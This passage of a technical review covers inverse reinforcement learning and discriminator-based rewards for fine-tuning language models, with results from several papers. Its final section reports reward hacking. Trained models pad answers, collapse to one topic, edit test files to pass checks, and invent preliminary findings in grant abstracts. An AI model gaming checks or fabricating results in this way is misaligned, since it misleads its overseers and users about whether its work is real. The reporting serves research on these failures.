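With sampling included, an online IQ-Learn step takes about 3.4 times as long as an MLE step for T5 base, 4.6 times for T5 large and 3.1 times for T5 XL. Separate machines can do the sampling in parallel, which shortens training but doesn't reduce the hardware needed. GAIL needs the same samples, plus a discriminator and a value network that each start as a copy of the language model.

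### Why the model's own text added so little

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested online inverse reinforcement learning with T5 base on GSM8K and found clearly more diverse output but hardly any gain in accuracy. Because of the worry about exposure bias, one would have expected the method to do best with online training. Online training did not improve translation performance either. Of the settings with 10% sampled text, the one that did best on the development data scored 34.50 on the test data, against 34.63 for its offline counterpart.

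Their explanation is that a model cannot take back text it has already written. To illustrate this, they built a toy problem in which an agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal, and each move has a 10% chance of knocking it off the row. In one version the agent can return by choosing the right action, while in the other it cannot return at all. The demonstrations contain no mistakes, so an agent trained offline never sees how to return.

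When return was possible, online training beat offline training by over 11% in success rate. When return was impossible, the difference was much smaller and within the error bounds. A language model cannot return unless it has something like Cundy and Ermon's backspace.

The toy problem slightly overstates the point. A writer can recover from a wrong phrase without deleting it, for example by correcting it in the next sentence, and a maths solution can reach the right number despite a false start. The earlier finding that language models tend to recover from their own errors also suggests that online training has less to fix. Both explanations predict a small gain, and the GSM8K result doesn't show which is right.

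### Trouble with GAIL

GAIL depends on sampled text and was the hardest method to train. Its discriminator gives a reward for each token. The model can end the text at any point because "end" is another token, whereas in many control problems an episode ends when the robot reaches a certain state.

This freedom means that the sign of the reward strongly affects what the model learns. If every token earns −0.5, a five-token summary earns −2.5 and ending at once earns only −0.5, so the model learns to write nothing. It learns to ramble if every token earns +0.5, since a hundred tokens then earn 50. When Wulfmeier and colleagues transformed the discriminator's output so that it was always positive, their T5 large model often ran to the maximum length on XSUM and its ROUGE score dropped.

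GAIL training started from checkpoints already trained with MLE and included a penalty for moving away from the initial model. On XSUM, adding an MLE loss also helped considerably, though this was not necessary on GSM8K. The GAIL results therefore come from adversarial training combined with a good deal of MLE. They are a fair guide to how much work the method takes, but not to what adversarial training could achieve with better rewards.

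### A simpler rival

The TD penalty is one of several ways to keep a fine-tuned model's output diverse. Li and colleagues proposed another in the same year, called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation). For a demonstrated token $a$ its basic loss is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \sum_{a'} q(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi(a' \mid s), \qquad q(a' \mid s) \propto \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\beta},$$

where training treats $q$ as fixed in each step. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value they used, $q$ is a sharpened copy of the model's own prediction.

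A single update illustrates the effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the demonstrated one. In units of the step size, MLE raises the third token's logit by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, while GEM raises it by 0.83 and lowers the others by 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06. GEM therefore lowers the most probable wrong token more than MLE does, and lowers rare alternatives learned in pretraining less.

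If the model could fit the data perfectly, GEM would give each token a probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power β. For the two bridge summaries with a 3:1 split, the more common one would get a probability of 0.68, about what the TD penalty gives for one-token answers at λ = 0.25. But GEM works on each token separately, so its flattening doesn't weaken as answers get longer.

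Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM has the same gradient as MLE applied to the sharpened prediction $q$. At the optimum, GEM is therefore equivalent to ordinary MLE followed by sampling at temperature $1/\beta$, here about 1.43. They argue that fine-tuning is too short to reach the optimum, so GEM produces a different model from MLE.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written answers. A single answer was about as good under either loss, and the difference appeared when the model could try many times:

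| Test | MLE | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, win rate against GPT-4, one answer | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat, best of 32 answers | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| Code (HumanEval), one attempt | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Code, solved within 100 attempts | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, most probable answer | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| GSM8K, solved within 16 attempts | 88.8 | 91.1 |

The introduction to the GEM paper gives larger gains, 5 points for chat and 8 for code, than the 3.1 and 7 in its results. GEM also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning, the average score across six general tests fell by 0.3 points with GEM, compared with 1.5 with MLE. GEM runs nearly as fast as MLE and needs no sampling.

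Later tests by other groups give stronger evidence that diversity increases than that it is useful. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On short stories, GEM increased diversity, lowering Self-BLEU from 22–25 under MLE to 12–14, but quality fell slightly on every model. On GSM8K, their three maths models solved fewer problems within several attempts under GEM than under MLE (73% against 79% for the smallest), although a larger share of individual attempts were correct. This suggests that more diverse wording does not always bring more diverse solutions.

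Chen and colleagues measured performance after reinforcement learning, which diversity is supposed to help by giving the model more to explore. GEM made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's output on competition maths more diverse, lowering Self-BLEU from 43.1 to 38.5. But after reinforcement learning, the model averaged 32.7% on eight maths tests when it started from GEM and 35.7% when it started from MLE. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.5% with GEM and 56.0% with MLE. Chen and colleagues' own loss, which encourages variety only at tokens where the model is unsure, reached 37.7% with Llama and 57.2% with Qwen. These results are relevant to the TD penalty because it applies at every token, and Wulfmeier and colleagues left open whether the extra diversity it produces would help later training.

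There is no known independent replication of the 2024 results and no known direct comparison of the TD penalty with GEM. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) cites the 2024 work as a precursor, but its main experiments compare a different method with SFT, preference-pair training, and reinforcement learning on a fixed score.

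## Rewards learned from examples and the relation to RLHF

The demonstrations behind inverse reinforcement learning carry no direct information about which other answers would be worse. RLHF's comparisons do, but both answers in a pair may be poor. RLHF usually turns comparisons into scores by assuming that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

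so a summary that scores one point more than its rival should win about 73% of the time.

The method of Wulfmeier and colleagues also belongs at a different point in training:

| | SFT with the TD penalty | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Example answers | Pairs of answers with the better one marked |
| What training fits | One network whose logits give both policy and reward | A reward model, then a policy |
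| When the model samples | Never (offline), or for part of each batch (online) | To produce answers for people to compare, then throughout reinforcement learning |
| Place | Replaces plain SFT | Follows SFT |

A developer could therefore use both. The penalised loss would produce the model that RLHF starts from, and its implicit reward could supplement the reward fitted to comparisons. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) argued for a reward that needs no comparisons, because comparisons are noisy and expensive, they require an assumption like the formula above, and outside annotators may not be allowed to see private data.

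### How informative is the implicit reward?

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether the implicit reward tracks quality. They added up the reward over each answer that fine-tuned models gave to the validation prompts, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between these totals and the usual task metrics. The correlation is 1 when the answers have the same order under both scores and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

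| Task and metric | Online IQ-Learn | MLE |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The IQ-Learn models were trained with 10% sampled text, and the correlations were consistent across tasks only when training included such online data. On WMT22, the correlations also rose with λ. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the correlation was lower on GSM8K because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward is summed over every token.

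MLE is a weak baseline here. With $\gamma = 1$ and a value of zero for finished text, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the total reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(s_0) + \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Plain MLE does not fix the overall level of the logits, so its $V(s_0)$ is close to arbitrary and can outweigh the second term. The log-probability of the answer alone would have been a fairer comparison.

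The formula also suggests a limit on what RLHF could gain from this reward. $V(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so if two summaries of the bridge report have log-probabilities of −8 and −12, their rewards differ by 4 whatever $V(s_0)$ is. The reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt by the model's own log-probability, with small corrections when $\gamma$ is below 1. RLHF needs to compare answers to the same prompt, but the correlations above pool answers to different prompts. Part of the 0.64 may just reflect that some Reddit posts are easier to summarise than others.

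Reinforcement learning on this reward alone would push the model towards answers it already gives a high probability, which would undo the diversity that the penalty had preserved. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not train a model on the reward, so their correlations are evidence that the reward contains some information about quality, but not that training on it would improve a policy.

### Does diversity after SFT help later training?

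They also left open whether the extra diversity helps RLHF. It might, because RLHF penalises drift from the SFT model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the reward model scores the summary "Cracks force closure of town bridge" one point above the only alternative, "Council closes bridge after inspection". If the SFT model gives the better summary a probability of 1%, RLHF can raise it only to about 7%. If a more diverse SFT model gave it 30%, RLHF could raise it to about 76%.

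The experiments described earlier give only partial support. Chen and colleagues' models gained from variety where their predictions were uncertain, but not from GEM, which encourages variety at every token. The later advantage from Wang and colleagues' χ² loss was small. The location of the variety therefore seems to matter, and the TD penalty may not help because it also applies at every token.

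Low diversity can also limit a reward that only selects among answers. Wiliński and colleagues used a reward learned from demonstrations to pick the best of 16 answers from the same model. The chosen answer beat a random one in 58.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The 16 candidates often resembled one another, which they suggest is a reason for the modest gain.

### Training on the reward that SFT implies

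An ordinary SFT model implies a reward too. After proving that SFT is a special case of IQ-Learn, Li and colleagues used this reward for further training. The log-probability of each token would be an obvious choice, but it is never positive, so the model could raise its total by writing less. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

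$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of SFT has a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 has a reward of $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public dataset with AI-written answers, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the final models' answers with those of the SFT model on three sets of instructions. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

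| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 |

Without the halfway checkpoint, win rates dropped to between 40% and 51%. Restoring the value terms, which makes the reward more like the implicit reward of the 2024 paper, lowered win rates by about 2 to 9 points.

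It may seem odd that a model can improve on data it has already learned from. If a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ keeps the policy near the SFT model, the best policy for this reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Reinforcement learning thus continues to change the model in the same direction as SFT. With $\beta = 1$, if an answer's probability doubled in the second half of SFT, reinforcement learning would double it again, before normalisation. In 2024 Sun and van der Schaar had made a similar comparison by training a classifier to distinguish the SFT model's answers from those of the initial model. They avoided using the demonstrations as positive examples because a classifier can recognise an expert's style without learning what makes the answer good.

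### Eight features instead of the whole text

Wiliński and colleagues addressed the same problem by restricting what the classifier sees. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the proportions of five topics, and length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward is the logarithm of the regression's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. A developer can inspect all 44 coefficients, but can't inspect a neural reward model this way. PARED refits the regression on recent answers as the policy changes.

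GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and ties left out.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8% |
| Preference-pair training (DPO) after SFT | 82.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, after SFT | 73.8% |

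With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT alone did better than PARED alone, and adding PARED to SFT improved the result further. With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone reached 64.6%, compared with 57.9% for SFT alone.

On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED raised the SFT model's win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but using the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly as the reward gave a win rate of 75.9%. PARED also needs those scores as features, so some of its benefit may come from the 27-billion-parameter evaluator rather than the demonstrations.

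### A trained judge as the only reward

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, went further by using a judge's score as the entire reward. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a model writes its reasoning and then an answer. A separate language model, the judge, receives the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning. It estimates the probability that the answer comes from the reference set, and this probability is the reward. The judge keeps training on reference answers and the model's latest attempts.

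They tested RAL on three tasks where a program can check the answer, but used the program only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, combining given numbers to reach a target by editing a Python file (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from its SMILES code, a text notation for its structure. For example, ethanol's SMILES code is CCO and its formula is C₂H₆O. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the judge's size in billions of parameters. "Verifiable reward" means reinforcement learning with the checking program as the reward.

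| Task | RAL, larger judge | RAL, smaller judge | SFT | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.949 (4B) | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.005 | 0.938 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.878 (32B) | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.449 | 0.858 |
| SMILES-to-formula | 0.816 (32B) | 0.773 (8B) | 0.945 | 0.679 |

The references contain answers without reasoning, so the SFT column is not a fair test of imitation in general. For 4,812 × 3,907, SFT trains the model to write 18,800,484 immediately, although the first digits can depend on carries from the later ones. The RAL model can work through the multiplication step by step before answering. On the SMILES task, where written reasoning seems to matter less, SFT beat both forms of reinforcement learning.

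RAL's lead over the verifiable reward is within the error margins on the first two tasks and well outside them on the third. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL longer than the baselines and reported each method's best score on the evaluation set. It is safer to conclude that a good judge can match a checking program on these tasks than that it beats one.

A judge could plausibly do better sometimes because it can distinguish between wrong answers. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and samples eight answers, all eight are wrong in about 66% of groups. The model then learns nothing about the task from a pass-or-fail reward, while a judge can still score the less wrong answers higher. In the multiplication and Countdown-Code experiments, larger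 judges' scores followed the size of the error more closely.

Three related methods use different information. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which trains a single model both to write answers and to pick out the expert's answer from a pair. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes R-AIRL, which learns to score reasoning from experts' written reasoning. The best variant of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents VARL, which keeps the checking program and multiplies its pass-or-fail result by a discriminator's estimate of how likely the answer is to be a demonstration.

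### Why sampling became worthwhile

The 2024 paper favoured offline training because sampling was expensive and barely improved accuracy. All the later methods sample during reinforcement learning, and all except Dense-Path REINFORCE train a judge or discriminator against the model. The change probably owes most to models that reason before they answer. If $z$ is the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the likelihood of a demonstrated answer is

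$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z, a \mid x),$$

a sum over every possible chain of reasoning. Cai and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this sum in practice. MLE and the TD penalty both need a known sequence of tokens, so they can train only on bare answers or on reasoning that somebody has supplied. With a reward on the answer, the model can sample its own reasoning and learn which kinds lead to good answers.

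Reasoning also weakens the 2024 explanation that online training brings only a small gain because a model cannot take back its own text. A reasoning model can try a combination of numbers, find that the total is too high and try another before it commits to an answer. Cai and colleagues saw this behaviour emerge in RARO on number puzzles, but not in the SFT model. RARO solved 54.4% of the puzzles, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for training with a program that checks answers.

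Judges have also improved. GAIL's discriminator in 2024 was a copy of a small T5 model that scored individual tokens, whereas Bou and colleagues used judges of up to 235 billion parameters that read the whole answer. Public software for reinforcement learning has made the experiments easier to run, especially outside large companies. But Wulfmeier and colleagues already had Google DeepMind's internal RLHF systems in 2024 and still found adversarial training difficult, so better software probably isn't the whole explanation.

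### Weak judges and unstable training

A judge can only reward differences it can detect. Multiplication has one correct answer and almost no room for style, so the judge has to base its reward on the number. Bug fixing leaves more room for style. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the discriminator alone, it learned to make small, human-looking edits but did not fix more bugs. When they included the checking program, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. A larger discriminator might have learned to recognise working code, but they did not test one. For its hardest task, RAL needed a judge about seven times the size of the model it was training.

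Training both sides at once is still fragile. RARO mixes old answers into the critic's training so that the critic can still detect earlier tricks. Without them, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Fanconi and colleagues found that rewarding every token could work much worse than giving one reward for the whole answer. A Qwen model solved 38.4% of GSM8K problems with per-token rewards and 85.8% with a single reward. Li and colleagues found that per-token rewards worked better with Dense-Path REINFORCE. However, their reward stayed fixed during training, and they credited each token with the rewards that followed it, while R-AIRL averaged the scores over the whole answer.

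### Exploiting the learned reward

A fixed reward avoids some of this instability but is easier to exploit. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting PARED's classifier, the SFT-trained model's average answer length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because longer answers scored better. Its win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when they kept refitting. Removing length from the features raised the fixed classifier's win rate to 83.7%. This fix was possible because length was a named feature, and a neural judge has no list of named features to check.

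Bou and colleagues trained a model to write biomedical abstracts, with rewards from a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed it a real one beside each generated one. The model's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When they instead used a judge trained alongside the model, the abstracts stayed biomedical and varied.

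Continued training can also reduce cheating against a faulty checking program. In Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, a model can pass by changing the test file, and a tenth of the demonstrations did so. Models trained on the test result alone after SFT cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty, compared with 1% for VARL. The VARL model started to cheat early in training, but the rate soon fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise the altered files as the model's work. This protection depends on most of the demonstrations being honest.

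Even a judge that is updated as the model improves rewards text for resembling the examples, whether or not it is true. In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Biomedical experts who saw a real abstract beside a generated one mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. As training went on, the abstracts began to include preliminary findings that supported their hypotheses. The model had no results to draw on, so it must have made these findings up, and a judge cannot check them from the title and abstract alone.
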